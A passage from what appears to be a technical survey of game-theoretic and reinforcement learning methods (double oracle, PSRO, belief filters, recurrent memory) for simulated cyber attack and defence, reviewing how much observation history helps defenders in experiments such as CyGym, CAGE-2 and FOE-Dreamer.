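| Round | Defender's pool | Attacker's pool | Equilibrium of the small game | New best responses |
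|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guard A | Strike A | Guard A, strike A (attacker wins 0) | Strike B |
| 2 | Guard A | Strike A, strike B | Guard A, strike B (attacker wins 3) | Guard B |
| 3 | Guard A, guard B | Strike A, strike B | Guard A with probability 2/3, strike A with probability 1/3 (attacker wins 2) | None |

In round 3, striking C would win the attacker only 1, and guarding C would raise the defender's loss from 2 to 4. Neither player can improve, so the two mixes are an equilibrium of the whole game. Server C never entered either pool, and the loop needed only four of the nine payoffs. The loop can skip many more payoffs in a network game, where each row of the matrix stands for a complete history policy.

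Double oracle must stop because there are finitely many deterministic policies and every round except the last adds at least one. If both players in the server game act on their last two observations, each has 128 policies, so the algorithm stops after at most 255 rounds, however long the game lasts. An equilibrium always exists here because each player draws a whole policy before play begins.

Nobody can compute the best responses in step 2 exactly on a realistic network. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, approximate them with reinforcement learning. PSRO also lets the modeller replace the equilibrium in step 1 with another rule for mixing the pool.

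To calculate exploitability, let g₁ be the most that player 1 could gain by switching to any other policy while player 2's strategy stays fixed, and let g₂ be the same for player 2. The usual definition is

exploitability = (g₁ + g₂) / 2

Some papers instead report the sum g₁ + g₂, called NashConv, and Lanier and colleagues use the larger of the two gains. In the three-server example, the attacker could gain 3 in round 1 and the defender could gain 3 in round 2, so exploitability is 1.5 in both rounds and then 0, which shows that it does not have to fall in every round.

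### Why the best response needs memory

The best response to a single opponent already solves a POMDP. With a pool of opponents, the policy that the opponent drew before play began is also hidden. Zhu and Lin (2025) prove in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* that the best response to such a mix solves a POMDP even when both players see the whole state.

Suppose the attacker's pool has two policies. One strikes server A in 90 per cent of rounds and server B in the rest, and the other does the reverse. The attacker picks one by a coin toss and keeps it for the whole game. The defender sees every past strike and must choose which server to guard next.

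| Past rounds the defender remembers | How often it guards the right server |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 5 | 89% |
| All, in a long game | Close to 90% |

Memory helps here only because it lets the defender work out which attacker it faces. If the attacker drew a new policy every round, each strike would be a fair coin toss, and past strikes would not help predict the next one. Zhu and Lin prove that drawing a policy once per game and drawing one every round give the same payoffs when the game repeats a single round, but their proof assumes that the responding player has no memory.

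They also show that when the state is visible and the opponent follows a single policy that uses the last K steps, some best response also uses only the last K steps. Against a mix of such policies, the best response may need the whole history, because evidence about which policy the opponent is using stays relevant however old it is, as with the phishing attacker who gets one attempt. A defender with a fixed window of recent steps therefore faces a harder problem against a pool of attackers than against any one of them.

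Including the opponent's policy also enlarges the hidden state. In *Anticipating Oblivious Opponents in Stochastic Games* (2024), each hidden state pairs the game's state with the opponent's current policy. Twenty machines with two possible conditions each and a pool of 12 attackers therefore give about 12.6 million hidden states, not counting the attackers' memory.

A learned policy can identify the opponent without an explicit belief. *Simplex Neural Population Learning* (2022) trains a network that receives its observation history and the probability of meeting each opponent. The network's rewards came close to those of exact best responses, and a second network could recover the opponent's likely identity from the first network's internal summary of the history. *Learning to Play against Any Mixture of Opponents* (2020) instead uses an explicit belief about which policy the opponent drew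 and separate estimates of each action's value against each policy.

### How many rounds can it take?

Each round of PSRO requires at least one full training run per player, so more rounds mean more training. Zhang and Sandholm proved that PSRO can need a very large number of rounds even in a small game with an obvious solution.

In their bigger-number game, each player picks a whole number from 0 to n − 1. Equal numbers tie. Otherwise, the bigger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is bigger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick n − 1.

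In double oracle, the largest number in the pools rises towards this answer by at most one per round. Suppose the largest number in either pool is 7. Both 8 and 500 beat everything in the pools, but 8 earns an extra point whenever the opponent plays 7, and no best response is above 8.

Zhang and Sandholm turn this into a POSG by having the players enter their numbers in binary, one digit per step, without seeing anything until the end. The state only has to record which of five cases holds so far: the numbers are equal, player 1 leads by exactly one, player 1 leads by more, player 2 leads by exactly one, or player 2 leads by more. A lead of two or more can never shrink to one, because each new digit doubles the lead and then changes it by at most one. A game with k digits therefore needs a number of states proportional to k, while each player has 2ᵏ numbers to choose from.

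Double oracle takes on the order of 2ᵏ rounds in expectation when it starts from random policies. With k = 20, the game has about a hundred states and a range of about a million numbers. One time in four, both players start in the lower half of that range, and double oracle then needs at least 524,288 rounds. The theorem also holds for approximate equilibria with a fixed error that doesn't shrink as k grows. The result doesn't depend on tie-breaking, because the small game's equilibrium and the best responses are unique in every round. Zhang and Sandholm have a similar example in which both players see the state, but it requires the algorithm to choose badly among equally good responses.

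A similar ladder could appear in a network game. If the defender looks for two alerts within five steps, the attacker can avoid triggering this rule by moving every fifth step. The defender then does best to widen the window to six steps, because a longer one collects more false alarms. The attacker responds by moving every sixth step, and so on. Routine maintenance would probably end this sequence early.

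Zhang and Sandholm report that, in practice, double oracle reaches strong play within tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games with too many states to list. Researchers have used versions of it for the video game StarCraft and a variant of the board game Stratego. These results don't contradict the theorem, which is about the worst case, and strong play is a weaker standard than low exploitability. Some variants of double oracle guarantee a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game tree, but a POSG's tree grows exponentially with the horizon, so the guarantee is weak for long games.

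Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, attribute slow progress to mixing rules that use only the payoffs inside the pools. For any such rule and any N, they construct a game with N policies per player on which the loop either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every policy first. A rule that uses payoffs from the whole game can solve the same game in a few rounds. With 100 policies and an equilibrium that uses three of them, it needs at most 5 rounds, while the rule limited to the pools needs at least 99.

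The full game's payoffs are not known for a real network, so Global PSRO estimates what it needs. Each round, it trains several candidate policies against different mixtures of the policies in the current pool. It then estimates how exploitable the best mixture would be if each candidate were added to the pool, and keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate. On several benchmark games, it reached lower exploitability than earlier PSRO methods with the same amount of play. The exploitability estimates come from trained opponents, so their accuracy depends on how well those opponents are trained.

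### Alternatives to a pool

In fictitious play, each player responds to the opponent's average past policy, so the method needs no matrix game. Neural fictitious self-play approximates this with two networks per player. One learns a best response by reinforcement learning. The other learns to imitate the player's own average behaviour and serves as the final strategy.

Using a single network to represent the average of the past policies avoids storing them all. But the average is equivalent to drawing one past policy at the start of each game, and a network that sees only a short window of recent observations may be unable to reproduce that.

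Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, question whether PSRO and neural fictitious self-play are worth using. They did 7,000 training runs on five board and dice games with hidden information and computed the exact exploitability of the resulting policies. Neither method outperformed general-purpose policy-gradient methods such as PPO, in which both players train against each other. Tuning mattered, and Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier comparisons used too little randomisation in the general-purpose methods.

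The finding weakens the case for using PSRO by default, but the five games are short and have fixed rules. Simulated networks have longer horizons and often general-sum payoffs, so the ranking could differ there.

### Simulating fewer payoffs

Adding one policy to each of two pools of k policies creates 2k + 1 new payoffs, and each takes many simulated games to estimate. In *Simulation-Free PSRO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that this simulation is the main bottleneck in PSRO's running time, so they replaced the growing pool with a limited window of strategies.

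Lanier and colleagues keep the whole pool but simulate only some of the payoffs. Their method, regret-weighted payoff sampling (RWPS), works as follows:

1. Describe each policy by a list of numbers, for example its average actions on a fixed set of test states.
2. Train a few small neural networks on every payoff measured so far to predict the others. Their disagreement shows how uncertain each prediction is.
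3. Solve many randomly varied versions of the predicted matrix game and record how much the equilibria use each policy.
4. Score each unmeasured payoff by multiplying its uncertainty by how much the equilibria use its two policies. Simulate the one with the highest score, except that with probability 0.15 a random one is simulated instead.

The random choices guard against policies that look alike on the test states but behave differently elsewhere.

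The method deliberately leaves some payoffs inaccurate, so it needs a bound that ignores errors that don't matter. The standard bound says that an equilibrium of the estimated game can be off by up to twice the largest payoff error anywhere in the matrix. Lanier and colleagues prove a sharper one. If D holds the defender's true payoffs, D̂ the estimates and q̂ the attacker's mix, the most the defender could gain by switching to another policy in its pool is at most

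ε_solve + 2 maxᵢ Σⱼ q̂ⱼ |D̂ᵢⱼ − Dᵢⱼ|

where ε_solve is the error left by the program that solves the matrix game. The same holds for the attacker. A policy's expected payoff is an average over the opponent's mix, so an error against an attacker policy with q̂ⱼ = 0 does not affect the defender's choice. The factor of 2 is there because the estimates can make a deviation look too poor and the current mix look too good.

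A payoff matters only if it pairs a policy with one the opponent uses in the equilibrium. In the three-server game, that includes all nine payoffs except "guard C against strike C". With 21 policies per player and an equilibrium that uses two on each side, it includes 80 of the 441 payoffs.

A second bound separates the two sources of error. With high probability, exploitability within the pools is at most

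ε_solve + 2(ζ + βw)

Here ζ is the statistical error from simulating each measured payoff only a few times, β is the largest prediction error, and w is the largest share of an opponent's mix that falls on predicted payoffs. Once every relevant payoff has been simulated, w is zero and prediction error no longer affects the bound.

Lanier and colleagues tested RWPS inside PSRO on two games with 21 policies per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. In one, each policy has a quality score that determines its payoffs. The other is Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide soldiers among several battlefields. The pools grew from 3 to 14 policies per player over 12 rounds. In each round a method could simulate 5 per cent of the payoffs, which is ten payoffs when the pools have 14 policies each. The table shows exploitability in the full game after the last round, averaged over 16 runs.

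| How the payoffs were obtained | Synthetic game | Colonel Blotto | Simulated games |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWPS | 0.024 | 0.082 | 256 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 0.091 | 0.222 | 256 |
| Randomly chosen payoffs | 0.113 | 0.293 | 256 |
| Every payoff simulated | 0.036 | 0.045 | 784 |

Minimum-regret-first search, the best of the other methods with a limited budget, explores around the pair of policies that currently looks closest to an equilibrium. The difference between RWPS and simulating everything was not statistically significant on the synthetic game, but simulating everything was clearly better on Colonel Blotto. The Colonel Blotto equilibrium uses about 12 policies on each side, so 82 per cent of the payoffs matter and few of them can be skipped.

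These results test the payoff estimates but not the training of history policies, because a best response in a 21-by-21 matrix can be looked up. They also depend on informative descriptions of the policies. In a smaller comparison where the descriptions were pure noise, RWPS reached 0.060 and minimum-regret-first search reached 0.053.

Lanier and colleagues also provide a certificate, an upper limit on exploitability that a modeller can calculate without knowing the true payoffs. It assumes every unmeasured payoff is as high as possible, so a bad prediction can't make it underestimate the gain from a deviation. The limit held in all 48 test runs but was loose, averaging about 0.94 on the synthetic games and 0.52 on Colonel Blotto, when the actual average exploitability was between 0.017 and 0.062. Much of the slack comes from simulating each payoff only four times. Tightening the certificate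 to 0.10 on the synthetic game would take 8,080 simulated games, compared with 1,764 for simulating the whole matrix four times.

The certificate covers only deviations to policies already in the pools. It would be the same even if an attacker policy outside the pool could defeat the defender every time. It also depends on the simulator's payoffs being correct.

### Looking for a better opponent

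To find deviations outside the pools, a modeller has to compute a best response among all policies. According to *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026), this can be done exactly only in small discrete games. Rudolph and colleagues used specialised programs to compute exact best responses in games with millions of decision points. For a network simulator, modellers usually freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it instead, then do the same with the roles reversed.

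Any gain the trained attacker makes, measured over enough fresh games, shows a real weakness in the defence. A failure to gain is only weak evidence that the defence is sound, since training may have been too short or got stuck. The measured exploitability is therefore a lower bound on the true value. PSRO can also stop too early for the same reason, because its loop ends when training fails to find an improvement, even if one exists.

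*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) measured how much of the largest possible gain a trained opponent finds, using games where that gain is known exactly. In Leduc poker, a tiny poker game, a neural network found 86 per cent of it against a player who acts at random. In a much larger poker game, the network found 69 per cent against a player who always calls, while a simpler search with hand-written poker rules found 99 per cent. Against a random player in that game, the network found 99 per cent and the simpler search 65 per cent. It is therefore safer to use several kinds of test opponent and report the largest gain than to rely on one.

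Playing against a strong opponent is not a substitute for this test. Timbers and colleagues trained a poker player by ordinary reinforcement learning, and it lost 0.72 per game to a player close to equilibrium. An opponent trained specifically to beat it did far better. The reinforcement learning player's NashConv was 4.78, slightly worse than the 4.74 of a player that acts at random.

A test opponent with a short memory can miss ways to exploit a policy, however long it trains. In the two-server example, the attacker wins 1 in each round it strikes the unguarded server, and here each player also sees where the other went. If neither player's policies use memory, double oracle can return a mix in which the defender picks "always guard A" or "always guard B" with equal probability and keeps that choice. Any attacker without memory wins half the rounds on average against this mix, so the measured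 exploitability is zero. An attacker that remembers one round knows after the first round which server is guarded, so over ten rounds it wins 9.5 on average instead of 5.

A defender who tosses a new coin every round avoids this weakness, also without using memory. Zhu and Lin prove that in games with a visible state, an equilibrium exists among policies that use the last K steps and randomise at each step, and that even a player with unlimited memory can't gain by deviating from it. This protection requires randomising during play, whereas double oracle normally adds deterministic policies and randomises only when choosing a policy from the pool.

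It also requires a visible state. Suppose the defender secretly patches one of two servers at step 1, and a scan shows the attacker which one. The attacker strikes at step 3 and wins 1 if it picks the unpatched server. The defender could instead take both servers offline, which costs it 0.6. If both players act only on their latest observation, the attacker has forgotten the scan by step 3 and can win only half the time, so patching a server at random looks better than going offline. But an attacker who remembers the scan wins every time, which makes going offline the better choice. Testing the defence only against attackers with the same short memory as those in the pool would not reveal the mistake.

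## What do experiments in simulated networks show?

Researchers can use a simulator to measure how much a shortened memory lowers a player's score by training the same player several times with different records of the past. Almost nobody has done this for a network defender. Published experiments mostly compare whole systems that differ in memory and in several other ways, so memory explains at most part of each difference in score.

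CyGym is the clearest example of a two-player cyber game with observation-history policies, because Lanier and Vorobeychik explicitly replace both players' beliefs with a finite history of observations.

### The Volt Typhoon game

The main CyGym experiment imitates Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign that US agencies say has been compromising American critical infrastructure since at least mid-2021. Its intruders stay hidden for long periods, and based on the previous sections, such attacks seem hard for a defender with a short memory to counter.

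The simulated network has 10 devices, all Windows servers, and three of them are domain controllers, the machines that manage logins for the rest. The attacker holds 40 per cent of the servers at the start. It also holds five outside devices that connect to the network, and the defender can never win these devices back. A game lasts 30 steps, during which devices join and leave at random. Once the attacker holds a domain controller, all its later exploits succeed.

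The simulator stores six numbers for each device: its operating system, its software version, whether it is compromised, an anomaly score from the detector, whether the attacker knows about it, and whether it is on the network. The defender receives the same six numbers, except that the simulator blanks out those that would reveal a compromise. The attacker receives four numbers per device, not including the anomaly score, and sees blanks for devices it has not discovered.

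The defender gains 1 for each computing job that the network completes and 0.30 for cleaning a compromised device. It loses 0.01 for cleaning a device that was not compromised, 0.50 for each scan, and 1 for restoring the whole network from a saved copy. The attacker gains 1 for each new compromise (10 if it goes through a domain controller), 0.10 for each device it discovers, and more at every step for each device it holds.

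A device does no work for a few steps after a cleaning, and this lost work probably matters more to the defender than the reward for cleaning itself. If only the cleaning reward counted, the defender should clean any device whose probability of compromise is above 0.01/0.31, or about 3 per cent, and a precise belief would hardly matter. Because of the lost work, a good estimate of which devices are compromised is more useful when the jobs are worth more.

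### Choosing among a million sets of devices

Lanier and Vorobeychik solve the game with DOAR, their variant of PSRO. The game is hard to solve because each player has so many possible actions. A player chooses a type of action and any set of devices to apply it to, and with room for 20 devices there are more than a million sets for each type. Standard methods train a neural network to output a list of numbers, then round the list to an action, which is rarely a good combination.

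DOAR instead relies on its critic, a network that estimates the total future reward of taking a given action in a given situation. To choose an action, it

1. lists, for each device, every action aimed at that device alone, plus the option of doing nothing,
2. scores these actions with the critic and keeps the five best for each device,
3. draws one of the five at random, favouring higher scores,
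4. merges the choices for all the devices into one joint action.

DOAR's work grows in proportion to the number of devices instead of doubling with each one, but it can miss good combinations. Lanier and Vorobeychik give the example of two devices that each look only mildly vulnerable but would be worth attacking together. The merged action also has a single type, so a device that the search picked for one kind of action can receive another.

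Double oracle can use approximate best responses because any response that beats the current mix of strategies makes progress, though the loop may then stop too early.

### What the payoffs show

The table gives average payoffs, in the simulator's units, for three defences. The scheduled defence scans every seven days and resets everything every 30 days.

| Defence | Attacker's payoff, DOAR attack | Attacker's payoff, random attack | Attacker's payoff, no attack | Defender's payoff against the DOAR attack |
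|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOAR | 1,328 | 1,085 | 971 | −15 |
| None | 1,274 | 1,237 | 918 | −38 |
| Scheduled | 840 | 1,044 | 702 | −442 |

The DOAR attacker earns slightly more against the DOAR defence than against no defence. The game is general-sum and the defender is rewarded for completed jobs, so it apparently learns to tolerate many intrusions to keep the servers working. The scheduled defence cuts the attacker's payoff by 37 per cent, but the defender's payoff is −442 instead of −15.

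An attacker that does nothing still earns a reward of 971, because it starts with two-fifths of the servers and is rewarded for them at every step. The learned attack earns 357 more.

Lanier and Vorobeychik take the results as confirmation that the two DOAR strategies form an approximate equilibrium. Neither player gains by switching to random play or inaction, but these are weak tests. A trained opponent might still find a profitable deviation, and Lanier and Vorobeychik report no test against one. The payoffs of the two learned strategies against each other vary by about 0.001 between runs, which is too little for separately trained networks, so the runs probably reuse one trained pair.

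In a second version, the attacker also has one secret exploit, a zero-day, which the defender learns about only when the attacker uses it. Here the DOAR defence does hold the attacker back, to 612 compared with 954 with no defence. This is probably because the experimenters also scaled the value of the defender's work down to a hundredth, so the defender had much less to lose by interrupting it, rather than because of the secret exploit. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. When they raised the value of each job or the cost of defensive actions, the defender scanned less, and in extreme cases it stopped defending.

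The CyGym experiments also varied how much the defender knew, by telling it about an exploit that would otherwise have been secret. The defender did better with this knowledge in every case, and the benefit was greatest when there were few possible exploits. This comparison measures the value of one piece of information about the attacker, not the value of remembering past observations. No CyGym experiment compares different window lengths or includes a player that acts on beliefs, so the results don't show how much performance a player loses by using a finite history.

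### Does either network receive past observations?

Judging by the published sizes of the CyGym networks, neither player appears to have any history beyond its latest observation. With room for 20 devices, one observation contains 6 × 20 = 120 numbers for the defender and 4 × 20 = 80 for the attacker. The critic's input, which must also include the proposed action, is 158 numbers for the defender and 111 for the attacker, so one observation leaves 38 and 31 numbers for the action. Two observations would need 240 and 160 numbers, more than the whole input.

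This is an inference that only the code could confirm. It assumes that the critic receives uncompressed observations and that the network choosing the actions receives no more information than the critic does.

If the inference is right, the players still have some memory, because the simulator includes part of the past in each observation. Devices that the attacker has discovered stay visible to it, so each observation shows everything it has found so far. The defender's anomaly scores come from recent logs, but it has no record of when it last cleaned a device or how often a device has looked suspicious before. Against an intruder that causes one faint anomaly a week, that record would be more useful than the recent logs.

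The game is small enough to measure how much payoff a defender loses by acting only on its latest observation. Suppose the defender is unsure only whether each device is compromised and whether the attacker knows the device exists. Ten devices then have 4¹⁰ hidden states, or about a million, and a computer can track the exact probability of each. If the attacker acts only on its latest observation, a defender facing one fixed attacker policy has no hidden attacker history to estimate. An experimenter could train one defender on these probabilities and another on single observations, against the same attackers, and compare their payoffs. Devices that join and leave would make the calculation larger, but tracking a sample of possible states would probably be accurate enough.

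### From ten devices to twenty thousand

Scoring every device at every step is too slow for a large network, so Lanier and Vorobeychik added a filter in their 2026 paper and called the result MetaDOAR. A small neural network gives each device a relevance score based on the current observation, the device's number of connections, whether it is visible and whether the attacker owns it. DOAR then considers only the top-scoring device in a network of 10, the top four in a network of 10,000 and the top five in a network of 20,000. MetaDOAR also stores the critic's estimates and reuses them when a similar situation comes up.

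The payoff tests covered networks of up to 10,000 devices. At 1,000 devices, the average payoff per device was 0.140 with MetaDOAR and 0.070 with DOAR, and at 10,000 it was 0.010 and 0.006. At 10 devices it was 51.5 and 24.9, but both figures came from two training runs with an error of more than 20, so the difference means little. The 20,000-device network appears only in tests of speed and memory use, where some competing methods ran out of memory.

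These payoffs are hard to interpret as measures of security because each one is an average over both players. The paper's formal model is zero-sum, which would make every average exactly zero, so the positive numbers must come from CyGym's general-sum rewards, which the experiments reuse. Under those rewards, the defender loses whatever the attacker gains by holding a device, so that amount cancels out in the average. The average mainly reflects completed work and the rewards and costs of individual actions. A higher average therefore doesn't show that the defence improved or that the strategies are closer to an equilibrium.

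MetaDOAR also comes with a theorem about the cost of ignoring most devices. Let Δ be the largest amount that a player can lose at a single decision because the best action was on a device the filter removed. Against a fixed opponent, the total loss is then at most

Δ / (1 − γ)

With the discount factor of γ = 0.99 used in the experiments, that is 100 times Δ.

To prove the theorem, Lanier and Vorobeychik assume that a player can eventually work out the true state from its observations, which reduces the problem to one with a visible state. They call this assumption standard in the field, but it is a strong one for a defender. In the single-server game, one alert raises the probability of a compromise to 0.56, and no further calculation on that evidence can make the defender certain. Repeated alerts can bring it close to certainty, but an intruder that rarely acts triggers few of them. A player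 that always knows the state also has no reason to scan. The theorem therefore accounts for the loss caused by the filter but not the loss caused by limited memory.

### A sampled belief on CAGE-2

*Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (Le and Stadler, 2025) returns to using beliefs, this time in a large simulated network. Its model of CAGE Challenge 2 has 11 hosts in three subnets. The attacker must move from the user machines through the company servers to one operational server, then interrupt its service. The defender receives one of six possible signals per host, and can analyse a host, set up a decoy service, remove malware or restore the host.

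The model has about 10³⁹ states, so nobody could store an exact belief. Le and Stadler's method, belief-filter PPO, approximates it with a particle filter, a set of sampled states that fit the evidence so far. At each step it

1. picks one of the sampled states at random, puts the simulator into that state and simulates one step with the defender's last action,
2. keeps the resulting state if the simulated observation matches the real one, and repeats until the set is full again,
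3. picks one state from the new set at random and gives it to the policy network, which chooses the next action.

The attackers follow fixed scripts. B-line uses prior knowledge of the network to go straight to the operational server, while Meander breaks into every host it finds on the way. Le and Stadler trained a separate defender for each attacker. They compared these defenders with CARDIFF, the top entry on the challenge's leaderboard, which combines PPO with hierarchical reinforcement learning. They did not compare them with ordinary PPO.

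| Attacker | Steps | CARDIFF | Belief-filter PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | 30 | −3.41 | −3.42 |
| B-line | 50 | −6.41 | −6.24 |
| B-line | 100 | −13.76 | −12.82 |
| Meander | 30 | −5.64 | −4.22 |
| Meander | 50 | −8.69 | −6.92 |
| Meander | 100 | −16.60 | −11.56 |

Against B-line, the gap after 100 steps is 0.94, which is less than the penalty of 1 for restoring a single host and less than two standard errors over the 100 test runs. Against Meander, the gap is 5.04, or 30 per cent of CARDIFF's loss, and is far too large to be chance variation between test runs.

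A belief might well be more useful against Meander, because an attacker that wanders can be in many more places than one that takes the shortest route. But the experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the two systems differ in policy structure as well as inputs. The filter also runs a simulator in which the attacker follows its actual script, an advantage no real defender would have, so some of the gain may come from knowing the attacker rather than from remembering the past.

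A cleaner test would train the same PPO network separately on the latest observation, a window of observations, the sampled state and the true state. The score with the true state would show how much the network could gain from better information.

The policy receives only one state sampled from the belief, which doesn't show how uncertain the defender is. If the belief that a server is compromised is 0.56, the policy's input is "compromised" 56 per cent of the time. In any one step, the policy can't distinguish this case from one in which the server is almost certainly compromised. A policy that acts on the full belief could wait in the first case and reset the server in the second. The results therefore test one rough use of a belief, and a policy that received more of it might score higher.

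Le and Stadler also report that their method needs fewer training episodes than CARDIFF. Each of their training runs contains 400 × 100 × 100 = 4 million steps of play, not counting the steps that the filter simulates. With 100 sampled states, the filter would need to simulate at least 400 million steps, and more when unlikely events occur. For example, CAGE-2's monitoring detects 95 per cent of ordinary exploits, so after a missed one, only about one simulation in twenty reproduces what the defender saw.

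### Recurrent memory on a running network

*FOE-Dreamer* tests a defender with a recurrent memory on a network of eight virtual machines running real software. The defender receives new readings every five seconds and acts for 100 steps, or about eight minutes. Meanwhile, scripted users browse the web, copy files and log in to servers, so many alerts have harmless causes. Training lasts three days on eight copies of the network, which allows at most about 415,000 steps.

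Of the two scripted attackers, the "avoidant" one leaves a machine at the first sign of deception, while the "enticed" one carries on if the target looks valuable. If the attacker goes quiet for a few steps after a decoy alert, it may have given up or moved on to something else. The defender needs a record of the attacker's earlier behaviour to judge which is more likely.

FOE-Dreamer keeps such a record in two learned summaries. The summary of the hosts' condition is recurrent and has a separate part for the activity of ordinary users. The summary of the attacker's behaviour comes from an opponent encoder, which reads a window of recent steps. The ablation removes these features one after the other. Scores closer to zero are better, and each is an average over five training runs.

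| Defender | Avoidant attacker | Enticed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Full FOE-Dreamer | −48 | −38 |
| Without the separate part for user activity | −62 | −48 |
| Also without the opponent encoder | −78 | −58 |
| Rainbow | −102 | −76 |
| IQN | −118 | −84 |

Rainbow and IQN are standard methods that learn the value of each action from play, without a model of the network. They used the same stream of observations, computing budget and action set.

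The ablation removes only one form of memory, the opponent encoder. Without it, the loss is 16 points larger against the avoidant attacker and 10 points larger against the enticed one. These differences are only about 1.8 and 1.3 standard errors, so five training runs aren't enough to be sure of them. Even if the effect is real, it may come from extra supervision rather than memory, because the encoder is trained to predict the attacker's next action and target using the true answers, which Rainbow and IQN never receive.

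All three versions of FOE-Dreamer keep the recurrent summary, so the ablation doesn't measure its effect. The simplest version beats Rainbow by 24 and 18 points. That gap reflects both the recurrent summary and training on runs generated by the learned model, which is a large advantage when real steps are scarce.

In one diagnostic, a simple linear formula could recover 72 to 79 per cent of the variation in user activity from the part of the defender's memory reserved for it, but only 14 to 18 per cent from the other part. The defender had therefore learned to separate much of this background noise from the rest. Early in a run, before the encoder had enough evidence about the type of attacker, the defender still sometimes switched back and forth between isolating a machine and rebooting it.

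### History in training and in play

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ACDZero*, use the observation history mainly to plan ahead. Their experiments run on CAGE-4, a later challenge in which five defending programs each guard part of a network. Each program sees only its own area and can send the others eight-bit messages. The network changes from run to run, with 5 to 15 hosts in each subnet.

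At each decision, ACDZero condenses the observations so far into a summary and uses a learned model to simulate 16 possible continuations from it. This search produces better action probabilities than the policy network does, and training moves the network towards them. In the published equations, though, the search starts from the history, while the policy network takes only the current observation as input. If two histories end in the same observation, the network has to output the same probabilities for both, so when the search results differ, it can learn only a compromise between them.

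Over 100 runs of 500 steps, ACDZero scored −150 on average, compared with −194 for a method that represents the network as a graph. PPO and DQN, two standard learning methods that received the network as a fixed-length list, averaged −597 and −606. ACDZero's loss is about 23 per cent smaller than the graph method's. Li and colleagues report a 29 per cent improvement because they divide the difference by ACDZero's own loss.

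Switching from fixed lists to graphs improves the score by about 400 points, while everything ACDZero adds improves it by 44. A fixed list ties each input to a particular host, which helps little when every run has a different network. How a policy represents the present can evidently matter a great deal, so comparing two systems that differ in representation reveals little about the effect of memory. Li and colleagues attribute most of ACDZero's strength to learning from the search, and the history is only one input to that search.

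### Memory for a simulated attacker

The more direct comparisons involve attackers. Simon, Libin and Mees, whose windows and hand-made table are described earlier, trained the same kind of attacker with different forms of memory and found that keeping a history helped considerably. This may not hold for a defender, because old alerts lose value when the attacker moves or a machine is reset, while old scan results in their simulator stay true.

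Potteiger and colleagues trained attackers on CAGE-2 with and without a hand-made summary that gives the current stage of the attack, and found that including it can reduce the training an attacker needs. The attacker's observation already lists what it has discovered, so the stage may mostly present known information in a more convenient form. The result is therefore some evidence that good summaries help, and weaker evidence that longer memory does.

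### Attackers absent from training

Most of these experiments test a defender against the same attackers it trained with. Le and Stadler's defenders each face one known script. FOE-Dreamer is tested only against the two attacker profiles it trained with, and according to the paper, transfer to other attackers has not been demonstrated. ACDZero's test networks vary, but the attacker is always the same scripted program.

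Potteiger and colleagues started with defenders trained against the B-line and Meander attackers, then gave the attacker two new abilities. It could flood machines with traffic, and it could use a stealthier exploit that monitoring detects 10 per cent of the time instead of 95 per cent. An attacker that needs three exploits would set off at least one alarm almost every time with the ordinary exploit, but only 27 per cent of the time with the stealthy one.

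They then trained attackers to use the new abilities against the existing defenders, which were not robust to them. Further training against these attackers significantly improved the defenders' rewards and reduced the attackers' success, and the defenders could still cope with the two original scripts. Retraining recovered at least part of the loss even though the defenders still acted on the current observation alone. Defenders that also used past observations might have recovered more, especially since alarms are so rare.

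The CyGym payoffs include a similar case on the attacker's side. The DOAR attacker, trained to respond to the defender's equilibrium mix, earned 840 against the scheduled defence, while an attacker acting at random earned 1,044. Its training gave it no reason to learn how to handle regular resets. If it also saw only one observation with no clock in it, it couldn't have timed its moves around them.

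When the attacker is new, a method that relies on an explicit belief can fail more visibly than a trained history policy, which would still return an action. Belief-filter PPO keeps a sampled state only if the simulator, running the expected attacker, reproduces the real observation exactly. If a new attacker causes an observation that the expected one cannot cause, no simulation will match, and the published procedure will never stop searching. A designer could fix this by accepting near matches or by including several attackers in the simulator.

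Small changes to the network can do similar damage. Potteiger and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Wolk and others in which reordering the hosts or changing a few connections made trained CAGE-2 defenders significantly worse. The FOE-Dreamer paper cites a test of CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE challenges, in which policies trained in simulation succeeded only 66 per cent of the time on the matching emulator. Differences of this size could easily hide the effect of memory length.
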